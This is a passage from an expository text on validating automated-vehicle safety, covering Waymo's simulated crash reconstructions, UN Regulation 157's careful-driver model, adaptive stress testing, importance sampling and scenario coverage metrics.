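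Replacing the original driver with Waymo's software can change when the car reaches the junction. If the original driver was doing 20 mph over the limit, Waymo's car, which keeps to the limit, would arrive later, and the crash might not happen even though the software hadn't responded to anything. To prevent this, the team worked out where and when the two parties would have met if neither had reacted. They ran Waymo's car with the other party removed and adjusted its timing so that it reached that point at that moment. Then they moved its starting position back until the other party was out of sensor range, put the other party back in and ran the simulation. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

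| Type of crash | Initiator: avoided | Responder: avoided | Responder: less severe | Responder: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear-end | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

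In the initiator's role, Waymo's car avoided every crash without braking or steering hard, mainly by not repeating the human's error. For example, it stopped at a red light the human had run, or stayed in a lane the human had drifted out of. This is good for road safety but weak evidence of responsiveness, because people run red lights when they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and these causes don't affect software. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may start crashes in ways that people do not. Simulating crashes that began with human errors is a poor way to find those failures.

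The responder results are more informative. The car avoided 32 crashes, 20 without an emergency manoeuvre and 12 by braking or swerving hard. It made four junction crashes less severe after another vehicle turned left across its path at the last moment. The impact speed fell from 43 mph to 35 in the worst of these and from 39 to 13 in the best. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while it was stopped at a red light. These hardly count against its responsiveness, because it could have done little to help.

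The timing procedure also provides the contrast that Nozick's conditionals require, without the rail and shadow of a dummy on a test track. The simulated car drives on to the point of collision when the pedestrian is absent, but doesn't hit her when she is present. It might still have done the same for a rolling bin. To find out, the tester would have to replace the pedestrian with something else that moves the same way.

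There were also only ten such pedestrians. If they were a random sample of similar encounters, ten passes would show only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

### A fairer comparison and a larger set of tests

A study of fatal crashes includes only occasions on which people failed, and leaves out those on which a human driver braked in time and Waymo's car might not have. Almost any competent driver would do better in these 72 crashes than the drivers involved, so the 82 per cent avoidance rate in the responder role does not show how Waymo's car compares with ordinary human drivers.

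In 2022 Waymo's researchers compared the company's software with a better benchmark, a model of a sober human who never looks away from the conflict and is more consistent than any real driver. They reused the responder cases but left out those in which the car was hit from behind. The car entered a conflict that called for emergency action in 16 cases. The software avoided a collision in 12 of them, and the model driver in 10. Because an attentive human model came within two crashes of the software, much of the software's advantage over the original drivers probably came from paying attention.

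Waymo also tests its software on thousands of other conflicts taken from crash databases, recordings of human driving and its own road tests. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company aims for a representative sample of the conflicts that the car might reasonably meet in the responder role. It also simulates large volumes of driving with each candidate release, partly to find situations that the previous release handled correctly and the new one does not. These tests are easy to repeat after every update, unlike a mileage count.

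### From a description to a single run

Each Chandler crash was one reconstruction with one set of speeds and positions. Scanlon and colleagues say that some of the crashes were narrowly avoided, and that small changes in speed or position could have reversed the result. To support a claim about a range of situations, a tester has to vary those details. Scenario-based testing does this in four steps, here for a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead:

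1. The tester describes the course of events in words: a slower car in the next lane moves into the automated vehicle's lane. Engineers call this a functional scenario.
2. The tester chooses parameters and gives each a range. For a cut-in, these are the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how fast the other car moves sideways. This is a logical scenario.
3. The tester picks one value for each parameter, for example 60 km/h for the automated vehicle, 40 km/h for the other car, a gap of 11 metres and a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. This is a concrete scenario, and a computer can run it.
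4. The tester applies a pass criterion to the run.

For the third step, testers may work through a grid of values, draw values at random according to how often they occur in traffic, or use search methods to look for failures. Measuring how much of the range they have tested is a separate problem.

The second step limits what the simulations can show, because anything that is not a parameter stays fixed. If the other car's indicator is always off, no number of runs will show whether the system responds to indicators.

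Scenario tests measure the risk in a single scenario, which Betschinske and colleagues call microscopic risk. To work out the average risk, a tester has to weight each scenario's risk by how often the scenario occurs, and must have thought of the scenarios that matter.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The cut-in comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must take over when the system signals. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

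The regulation forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Guidance in an annex makes "preventable" precise with a model of a competent and careful human driver. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the system should avoid it too. For a cut-in on a dry road, the model uses these values:

| Stage of the model driver's reaction | Value |
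|---|---|
| Sideways movement from the lane centre before it counts as a cut-in | 0.375 m |
| Time to recognise the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time for braking to build up to full strength | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

The model driver detects a danger only when the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. It brakes but does not steer.

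Let v be the speed at which the automated vehicle is closing on the other car, in metres per second. The gap that the model driver needs, measured when the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, is the sum of the distance she closes before braking, while the braking builds up and under full braking:

gap = 1.15v + (0.6v − 0.46) + (v − 2.28)² / 15.2

In the example, speeds of 60 and 40 km/h give a closing speed of 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The three terms are 6.4, 2.9 and 0.7 metres, so she needs a gap of about 10 metres.

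- With a gap of 11 metres, she matches the other car's speed with about a metre to spare. A collision here would be preventable, and a system that had one would fail.
- With a gap of 8 metres, she is still pressing the brake pedal down when she hits the other car, at a closing speed of about 18 km/h. The model classes this collision as unpreventable.

The regulation also has a separate formula for cut-ins. It assumes gentler braking, at 6 m/s², but a delay of only 0.35 seconds, and it starts when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. For a car 1.9 metres wide crossing from a 3.5-metre lane at 1 metre per second, the formula requires the system to avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 8.5 metres, measured at the same point as before. Between 8.5 and 10 metres, the system therefore has to avoid a collision that the model driver would have had, while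 at 8 metres neither standard requires it to avoid one.

The model driver's reaction time determines in how many scenarios a failure counts against the automated vehicle, and the values are open to dispute. When researchers ran two driver models for the regulation through near-crashes from ordinary traffic, one generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other braked much earlier than the real drivers and may have been too sensitive to small sideways movements. A model that either brakes fully or does nothing also leaves out defensive driving, such as easing off long before an emergency when another car drifts towards the driver's lane. The regulation requires this kind of anticipation, but in general terms that are harder to turn into a pass criterion.

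Even with a sound criterion, the tester has to infer what would happen between the tested values. This is easy for braking, because a car that can brake in time from 11 metres away can also do so from 12. But perception software might recognise the other car at 11 and 13 metres yet miss it at 12, where its image merges with a bridge behind it.

### Whether the simulator is right

All of this assumes that the simulator correctly reproduces what the car's sensors would have detected, how the car would have moved and what other people would have done. If it gets any of these wrong, the run tests the automated driver in a slightly different situation.

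Small errors in a simulation matter most when a crash is only just avoided or only just happens. In the 11-metre cut-in, the model driver avoids the other car by about a metre. If the real delay were 0.2 seconds longer than the simulated one, the gap would shrink by another 1.1 metres and the cars would collide. They would also just touch if a wet road limited braking to 5 m/s². An automated vehicle reacts differently, but whether it avoids a crash in simulation depends on delays and grip in the same way.

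Testers can check the simulated car's movement directly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that compare the real car's braking with the simulator's. Waymo also says in the document that it would not judge its system ready on simulation alone or on real driving alone.

Sensors are harder to simulate. For the Chandler study, Waymo simulated the range, field of view and delays of its sensors and checked the simulation against recorded sensor data. But the simulation reproduced only average performance. Real sensors sometimes do worse, and the car may hit a pedestrian who steps out at such a moment. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, because police files seldom describe it. So a van that hid a pedestrian from the original driver may have been missing, giving the simulated car an earlier view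 of her. Scanlon and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the software could avoid so many crashes without emergency action. The other possible reason is that the human drivers were distracted.

Their five repetitions per case do little to settle the matter. Each case ended in a crash on all five runs or on none, and where crashes occurred, the estimated injury risk hardly varied. This shows that the simulator was consistent, but it would also be consistent if it left out the same van on every run.

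### When nobody else reacts

In the Chandler simulations, the other party carried on without reacting to Waymo's car, even if the real person had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this assumption generally conservative, because real drivers usually try to avoid a crash and their efforts would help. That is reasonable when the other driver brakes, but two people trying to avoid each other can also steer into the same space. In one of the head-on cases, Waymo's car moved to the right within its lane and let the oncoming vehicle pass behind it. This worked because the other vehicle kept to its path, and it might not have worked if that vehicle's driver had woken up and swerved.

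Leaving out other people's reactions can also make a manoeuvre look safer than it is. If the simulation has no car behind, the automated vehicle can brake hard without being hit. Replaying recorded traffic can cause the opposite error, because the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits a vehicle that a real driver would have slowed down for. The tester may then count a failure that the simulator produced.

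The conflict may depend on how the replaced driver behaved. Someone who turned left in front of a speeding car may have misjudged its speed, and might have chosen a different gap if the car had kept to the limit. Scanlon and colleagues accept that some of these crashes would not have happened with their car on the road, and that new kinds might, because people may misread what a driverless car is about to do. A simulation with unresponsive road users can therefore test whether a car gets out of the way, but not whether it can negotiate a narrow street with an oncoming driver, which requires each to respond to the other.

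To include such responses, the simulator needs a model of how people behave. Waymo was already using one for occasions when a safety driver had taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the company's engineers first simulated what the car would have done without the takeover and then, where necessary, how others would have behaved. The test then rests on two claims about what would have happened, one about the car and one about the people around it. The claim about people needs evidence too, and evidence is scarcest for emergencies, which testers most want to simulate.

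Developers increasingly train such models on data instead of writing rules by hand. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates camera images and matching laser scans, including for events its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado. A learned simulator can produce far more varied scenes than a set of police files can, but a realistic image of a pedestrian is not evidence that the simulated pedestrian moves as a real one would.

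One way to check a simulator is to compare its crashes with real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) makes this comparison for CrashSim, which generates crashes by retrieving similar cases from real crash records and using an AI model that interprets images to choose which vehicle will cause trouble and how. Emergency responses occurred in 22 per cent of the simulated cases and 32 per cent of real ones. Without the retrieved cases, the simulated figure fell to 12 per cent. Real crash data therefore halved the gap, but emergency responses were still nearly a third less common in simulation than in reality.

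The mix of crash types was closer to reality. The researchers measured it by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any group of crash types' share of simulated crashes and its share of real ones. The distance was 0.093, so no group's share was off by more than about 9 percentage points. Without the AI model that chose the vehicle, the distance was 0.281. A simulator can have roughly the right proportion of junction crashes and still be wrong about how people behave in them. The proportions matter a great deal for estimating average risk, but the behaviour matters more for finding out whether a car responds properly to a driver who is braking in panic.

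### What the new UN rules require besides simulation

Regulation 157 covers one limited kind of system. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted much wider rules for automated driving systems, in two legal forms. One is a regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, but it can take effect at the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It has legal force only in countries that write it into their own law.

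Both forms require more than simulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the main requirements. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and they are expected to use virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. They must run a safety management system and write a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Once the vehicles are in service, manufacturers must monitor them and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible.

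The rules contain few fixed tests. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This approach suits claims about how a system generally behaves, because a safety case can include what engineers know about the mechanism, such as why passing a test at 11 metres is evidence about how the system would behave at 12. But it also lets the manufacturer make the first choice of which scenarios matter, and the regulator has to notice what is missing.

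Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal under which these tests may also be virtual, and may fall inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system was designed for. Testing at and beyond the edge is a good way to find out where responsiveness ends. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the tests will share the simulator's errors. An assessor who wants an independent check of how the system responds to a pedestrian will have to run at least some of the same scenarios on a track.

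## Searching for failures: adaptive stress testing at a pedestrian crossing

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system violates its specification. After each simulated run, an algorithm changes the conditions to bring the vehicle closer to a failure. A tester who instead draws scenarios at random from ordinary traffic may run thousands of simulations without seeing a collision, because most traffic is easy to handle. Falsification suits claims that a single failure can refute.

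One such method, adaptive stress testing, was first developed to test collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings of them, and searched for the most likely way a collision could happen. The example is deliberately simple, which makes it easy to see what such a search can find and what it may miss.

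### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. In each, the tester disturbs the system's surroundings, for example by making a pedestrian slow down or adding an error to a sensor reading. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step of the simulation, and let p(x) be its probability in real traffic.

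- Falsification: find any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis: of all the x that make the system fail, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: add up p(x) over all the x that make the system fail.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road in ten time steps. In each step she keeps her pace with probability 0.976, slows down slightly with probability 0.01 or slows down sharply with probability 0.001, and the small remainder covers everything else she might do. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, used these values for other drivers at a junction. Now take two sequences that both end in a collision:

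| Sequence | What the pedestrian does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows sharply in step 4 and keeps her pace in the other nine | 0.001 × 0.976⁹ ≈ 0.00080 |
| B | Slows slightly in steps 3 and 7 and keeps her pace in the other eight | 0.01² × 0.976⁸ ≈ 0.00008 |

Either sequence would be enough for falsification, but a search for the most likely failure should return A, which is about ten times as likely as B.

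But suppose that slowing sharply causes a collision only in step 4, while slowing slightly in any two of the ten steps causes one. There are 45 such pairs, so collisions of the second kind have a total probability of about 0.0037, more than four times that of A. The overall failure probability is about 0.0045, and an engineer who repaired only the most likely failure would remove less than a fifth of that probability.

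### The search at the crossing

The simulated car in Koren and colleagues' experiment drives at 25 mph on an otherwise empty two-lane road. Its driving software is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle in front at a safe distance. The researchers adapted it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front, so the car stops for her. The software ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, which the researchers knew was unsafe.

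Each time step of the simulation works as follows:

1. The search algorithm picks six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are her acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of her position and velocity.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian, adds the errors to the sensor readings and smooths the result with a filter.
3. The driving software chooses how hard to brake or accelerate, and the simulator moves the car.
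4. The algorithm receives a score.

The algorithm sets everything that would otherwise be random, so replaying the same numbers reproduces the run exactly. This lets an engineer examine any collision step by step.

The scoring rule makes the algorithm prefer likely collisions:

- If the car hits a pedestrian, the score for that step is 0 and the run ends.
- If time runs out without a collision, the score is −10,000, minus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
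- In every other step, the score is −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance is from the average, roughly in standard deviations.

The large penalty makes any collision score higher than no collision, and the distance term steers early attempts towards the car. The third rule penalises unusual behaviour, measured against a model in which a pedestrian, on average, keeps walking as she was, whether or not a car is coming. "Most likely" therefore means most likely under this model, and the researchers leave a more realistic one to future work.

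The formula also only approximates probability. Under the normal distribution that the researchers assume, three disturbances of one standard deviation each are about 20 times as likely as a single disturbance of three standard deviations. But the three small disturbances have a total penalty of 2.1, against 1.4 for the large one, so the search would score the less likely sequence as better. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by using the logarithm of the probability itself.

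Koren and colleagues compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches more often. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the next disturbance from the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. They tried both in three scenarios. A score closer to zero means a likelier collision:

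| Scenario | Score: tree search | Score: reinforcement learning | Simulator steps: tree search | Simulator steps: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | −131 | −62 | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| 2. One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | −38 | −1.7 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| 3. Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | −161 | −52 | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

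Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Tree search did worse partly because it could not reduce the sensor errors exactly to zero, and the small errors that remained added up over the run. Without these small errors, its score in the first scenario would have been −71, only a little worse than reinforcement learning's.

The researchers say that reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps as tree search, but in the second scenario it needed 43 per cent. They had also multiplied the average for tree search by 100, because they thought a single run too unreliable. In the second scenario, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to reach its first collision. These figures exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning, though it is probably still the better method for long and complicated scenarios.

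The collisions themselves matter more for responsiveness. In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. In the second, the pedestrian did little that was unusual. She walked towards the crossing at a normal pace, and the car ignored her until she was in the road, when it had too little time to stop. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this collision and suggest that it should look for people beyond the kerb.

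### Estimating a failure rate by importance sampling

The score of the likeliest failure is not a failure rate, and neither is the share of searches that end in a collision. Importance sampling estimates the rate from a test that makes dangerous events more common, by correcting for their true rarity. The tester draws N disturbance sequences from an artificial distribution q instead of the real one, p, and gives each failure a weight:

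P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on sequence xᵢ and 0 otherwise. If a sequence is a thousand times as common in the test as in traffic, each failure on it has a weight of 1/1000.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car hits her in a fifth of those cases. The true collision rate is then 2 in 100,000, and a tester who sampled ordinary encounters would need about 5 million runs to see 100 collisions. If the tester instead makes her step out in half of the simulated encounters, 1,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as the one from 5 million ordinary runs.

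The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, provided that q gives some chance to every failure that can happen under p. Even then, nearly every individual study can report a rate that is far too low. Suppose pedestrians also turn back halfway in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car always hits them. The true rate is then six times as high, at 12 in 100,000. If the test includes this behaviour only once in a million runs, a tester who does 1,000 runs will almost certainly never see it and will report 2 in 100,000. In the rare study where it does appear, its weight is 100 and the estimate jumps to about 10 per cent. These rare overestimates bring the average over many studies up to the true rate.

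The best q would sample only failures, in proportion to their real probability. Nobody can construct it exactly, because that would require already knowing the failure probability. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) add that the estimate's variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of quantities that define a scenario, unless q is well designed. It is also hard to know how far to trust an estimate from few simulations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a limited number of runs.

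### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used AI to design q for whole stretches of traffic. Most of their simulated vehicles behave like the human drivers in large recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

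Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether there will be a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore trained only on moments when a crash was near, which is why they call the method dense. In one experiment, this excluded 99.3 per cent of time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, whereas it made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning.

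They measured the speed-up by counting the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
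| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles that the researchers added to its view of the road. The figures of 25 million and 21 million must have been calculated, because nobody could drive a real car round a track that many times.

The evidence that the estimates are correct comes from the simulated highway, where the researchers also ran about 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed with the rates from those tests, even though crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the trained traffic. The researchers also tried a more usual training procedure, in which the network learned from the traffic it was generating. Crashes became more common during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. The network had probably concentrated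 on some kinds of crash and neglected others, as in the example of the pedestrian who turns back. The researchers could detect this only because they had the ordinary tests for comparison. They varied only the road layout and other vehicles' movements, and left other factors, such as weather, to later work.

### Recent tests of more capable software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in a two-part test for outside assessors. One part resembles a driving test, with a fixed set of cases for each skill. The other estimates a crash rate by importance sampling in simulated city traffic. To make the simulated drivers err, the researchers gave each a chance of temporarily overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. They tuned these errors until the simulated crashes matched Michigan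 crash records.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the latest version of Autoware passed the cases for 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 simulated miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then corrected.

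The speed-up may not extend to failures peculiar to a machine. Liu and colleagues' simulator identifies which manoeuvres would endanger the vehicle by modelling how a human driver would respond. Where the model predicts no danger, the traffic stays ordinary. So if the software fails in a situation that people handle easily, that failure will occur in the test about as rarely as in ordinary driving.

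Autoware is less mature than commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to apply adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work and employs three of its authors. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the search adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

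Ordinary random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, and diffusion-based failure sampling, introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), did so in about 3 per cent of 300. The diffusion-based method repeatedly trains a generative model on the sensor errors that bring the vehicles closest together, then uses the model to generate new errors. Its few collisions were more varied than those from stress testing and required much more probable errors. The 94.6 per cent measures how well the stress-testing search had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would have one.

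### What a failure counts against

If the simulator is accurate, Koren and colleagues' second scenario refutes the claim that their car avoids every pedestrian who walks across at a normal pace. It also undermines weaker claims, because the collision needed almost no disturbance and few scenarios are closer to ordinary traffic than a pedestrian who just keeps walking.

Other failures have much less effect on a claim about a regular pattern. If the truck hits another vehicle only when its sensors make a long and very improbable series of errors, it may still respond reliably to vehicles that cut in. Warner and colleagues checked how isolated the failures they found were by moving the cut-in 5 metres nearer or farther. The errors the search had learned to produce caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance, so the failures did not depend on one exact cut-in distance. The tester also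 knows exactly which sensor errors the search added, and can repeat the run without them to see whether the planning software would have responded correctly to accurate information about the road.

Failures that cluster around one kind of reason are stronger evidence against a system's responsiveness to reasons. Autoware had no collisions in 50 cases, each run three times, when a pedestrian crossed at a marked crossing, but it collided 79 per cent of the time when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Liu and colleagues excluded cases in which a collision was unavoidable, so those can't explain the difference. The results at marked crossings therefore don't show, on their own, that the software is responsive to pedestrians.

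A cluster of failures may also come from the search method rather than the vehicle. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for 25 failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. When the researchers rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, it returned 15 of that kind, 4 in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which one car followed the other too closely, although the software had not changed. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar distortion in another search method, which found too few failures in two regions and too many in a third where they were rare. To show that a cluster comes from the vehicle, a tester needs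 to test each kind of reason a similar number of times, as in Liu and colleagues' fixed cases.

Some collisions don't show a fault in the automated system, because no driver could have avoided them. A car that stopped before the collision has already done what the pedestrian's presence requires. Warner and colleagues found nine collisions by diffusion-based sampling. They class five as failures of the planning software and four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s² to prevent them.

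Corso, Du and colleagues tried to exclude unavoidable collisions from the search with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for who is to blame in a crash. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules beforehand. The search stopped returning cases in which the car was blameless, and found some in which sensor errors made it drive on when a pedestrian walked out in front of it. But the rules apply only once a collision is imminent. A car that does not slow down for a child waiting at the kerb has broken none of them until she steps out, so the search can miss a failure to anticipate.

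### When the search finds nothing

Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs without a collision are good evidence that, under the sensor errors they assumed, the truck fails in fewer than about 0.15 per cent of such cut-ins. They do not rule out failures, and the other two methods found some. An adaptive search that finds no failures does not support even such a bound, because its runs are not a random sample. The value of its result depends on whether the search would have found a failure if there had been one.

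Let s be the probability that the search would find a certain kind of fault if the vehicle had it. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the vehicle has the fault by 1 − s. If an engineer starts out thinking there is an even chance of such a fault, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9 per cent when s is 90 per cent, but only to 47 per cent when s is 10 per cent.

A tester can estimate s by planting faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. Koren and colleagues did something similar. They knew that their car ignored people beyond the kerb, and both search methods exposed this fault. If a search finds all 20 planted faults, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 86 per cent of similar faults.

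It is harder to know whether real faults resemble the planted ones. Testers can only plant faults they have thought of, and obvious faults make the search look better than it is. Warner and colleagues also tested a simple driving model, which crashed in 40 per cent of ordinary random runs. Failures in such a model are very easy to find, so a search that finds them may still miss failures in commercial software.

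The result also depends on the settings of the search. Warner and colleagues tested the same truck software at different learning rates, which control how much the algorithm changes in response to each batch of results. At one rate, 96 per cent of training runs ended in a collision, compared with 3 per cent at both a higher and a lower rate. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to raise the crash rate of a vehicle for which dense training found many crashes. A tester should therefore run the search on the planted faults with exactly the same settings and computing budget as the real search.

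Some search methods are mathematically guaranteed to explore the whole space of possible inputs eventually. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, get this guarantee by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and choosing the next test partly by where the model's predictions are most uncertain. They tested a system that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. With two parameters, an engineer can see on a chart which areas the tests have covered.

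The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many tests, and the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of their number, so ten times as many tests take a thousand times as long. At the pedestrian crossing, the tester chooses six numbers in each of up to 100 time steps. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^600 sequences, or about 10^180. No search will explore more than a tiny part of that space, so we can infer little from the guarantee about a search that stopped after a million steps. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners in industry already use related methods but regard the number of dimensions as a key limitation.

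Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar untested ones, and they space the tests more closely where the cases are harder. If the vehicle passes every test, they certify, at a stated level of confidence, that it has the skill. But in their worked example they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the confidence comes largely from the assumption. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a stronger assumption, that a vehicle that passes the most critical case should in theory pass all the easier ones. This holds only if the software always chooses the most appropriate action. The assumption resembles Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason, and it is just as doubtful for a learned system.

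Liu and colleagues also leave out the cases they class as trivial, in which the vehicle has to do little or nothing to avoid a collision. This saves effort if the same situations are difficult for the software as for people. But they cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes were not preceded by unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour. A search that concentrates on what is hard for a human driver could find no failures even if the vehicle still fails in situations that nobody thought worth testing.

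## A test suite with full parameter coverage, and what it leaves out

A tester can spread tests across a range of situations, instead of searching for failures, and measure what share of the range they reach. This measure is called a coverage metric. In ordinary software testing, it may be the share of lines of code that the tests have run. For driving, someone first has to define the situations to count, and the score depends heavily on how they define them.

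### A perfect score

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported full parameter coverage. They used a language model to turn written descriptions of hazards into code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran 1,024 simulations. In half, a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the car's path, and in the rest, another vehicle caused the danger, for example by braking suddenly. They tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is much simpler than a commercial system.

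They described each scenario by five parameters and divided the range of each into a few values, or bins:

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20–50 km/h | 7 | 7 |
| Pedestrian's or cyclist's speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 5 | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 30–100° | 8 | 8 |
| Initial distance | 10–50 m | 9 | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0–5 s | 6 | 6 |

Their Scenario Coverage Index, or SCI, is a weighted average of the share of bins tested for each parameter j:

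SCI = Σ wⱼ × (bins tested for j / all bins for j)

The weights add up to 1, and here each is one fifth. Since the tests reached every bin, the index is 1. Scenarios that experts wrote by hand scored 0.68, and scenarios from templates scored 0.82.

The car's performance has no effect on the index. The autopilot had 127 collisions, 89 of them in the 512 runs with pedestrians or cyclists, but the index would still have been 1 if the car had crashed in every run. The researchers also varied weather and light, but neither is among the index's five parameters, so a suite run entirely at noon in sunshine could also score 1. Yet they found that in rain and poor light the car sometimes detected people late and had to brake sharply.

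Chandra Shekar and Arab also counted the combinations of values that they considered critical, such as a high speed with little time left before a collision. Their suite had a perfect index but tested 87 per cent of these combinations.

### Singles, pairs and triples

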